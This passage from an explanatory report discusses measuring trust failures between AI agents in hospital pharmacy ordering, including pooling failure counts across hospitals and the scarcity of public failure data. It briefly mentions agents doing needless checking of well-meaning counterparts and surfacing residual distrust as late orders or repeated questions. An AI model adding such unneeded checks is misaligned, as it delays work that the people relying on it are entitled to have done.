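Organisations may be able to share enough information without exposing patients' records. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Hospitals could similarly pool counts of failures and orders. Ten pharmacies of this size could collect 171,000 orders in a little over four months, while one would need three and a half years. Each pharmacy should run both arms, so that differences between hospitals aren't mistaken for effects of trust.

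Reid and colleagues' failure modes do not include needless checking between well-meaning agents, so the hospitals would have to add their own measures of it. The formula is also not useful when an agent meets unknown parties on the open internet, where an auditor has no known error rate and no reason to presume good faith. Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any of these parties may be hostile.

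No operator seems to have published measurements like the ones in this section by early October 2026, though some may keep them privately. Reid and colleagues' findings suggest two reasons. When they spoke with companies around the middle of 2026, deliberate coordination between agents was still rare. Data on real failures also remain scarce, because public databases record harm only after it becomes public, and concern about reputation discourages companies from reporting the smaller failures they discover internally. Residual distrust would mostly appear among those smaller failures, for example as a late order or a repeated question.
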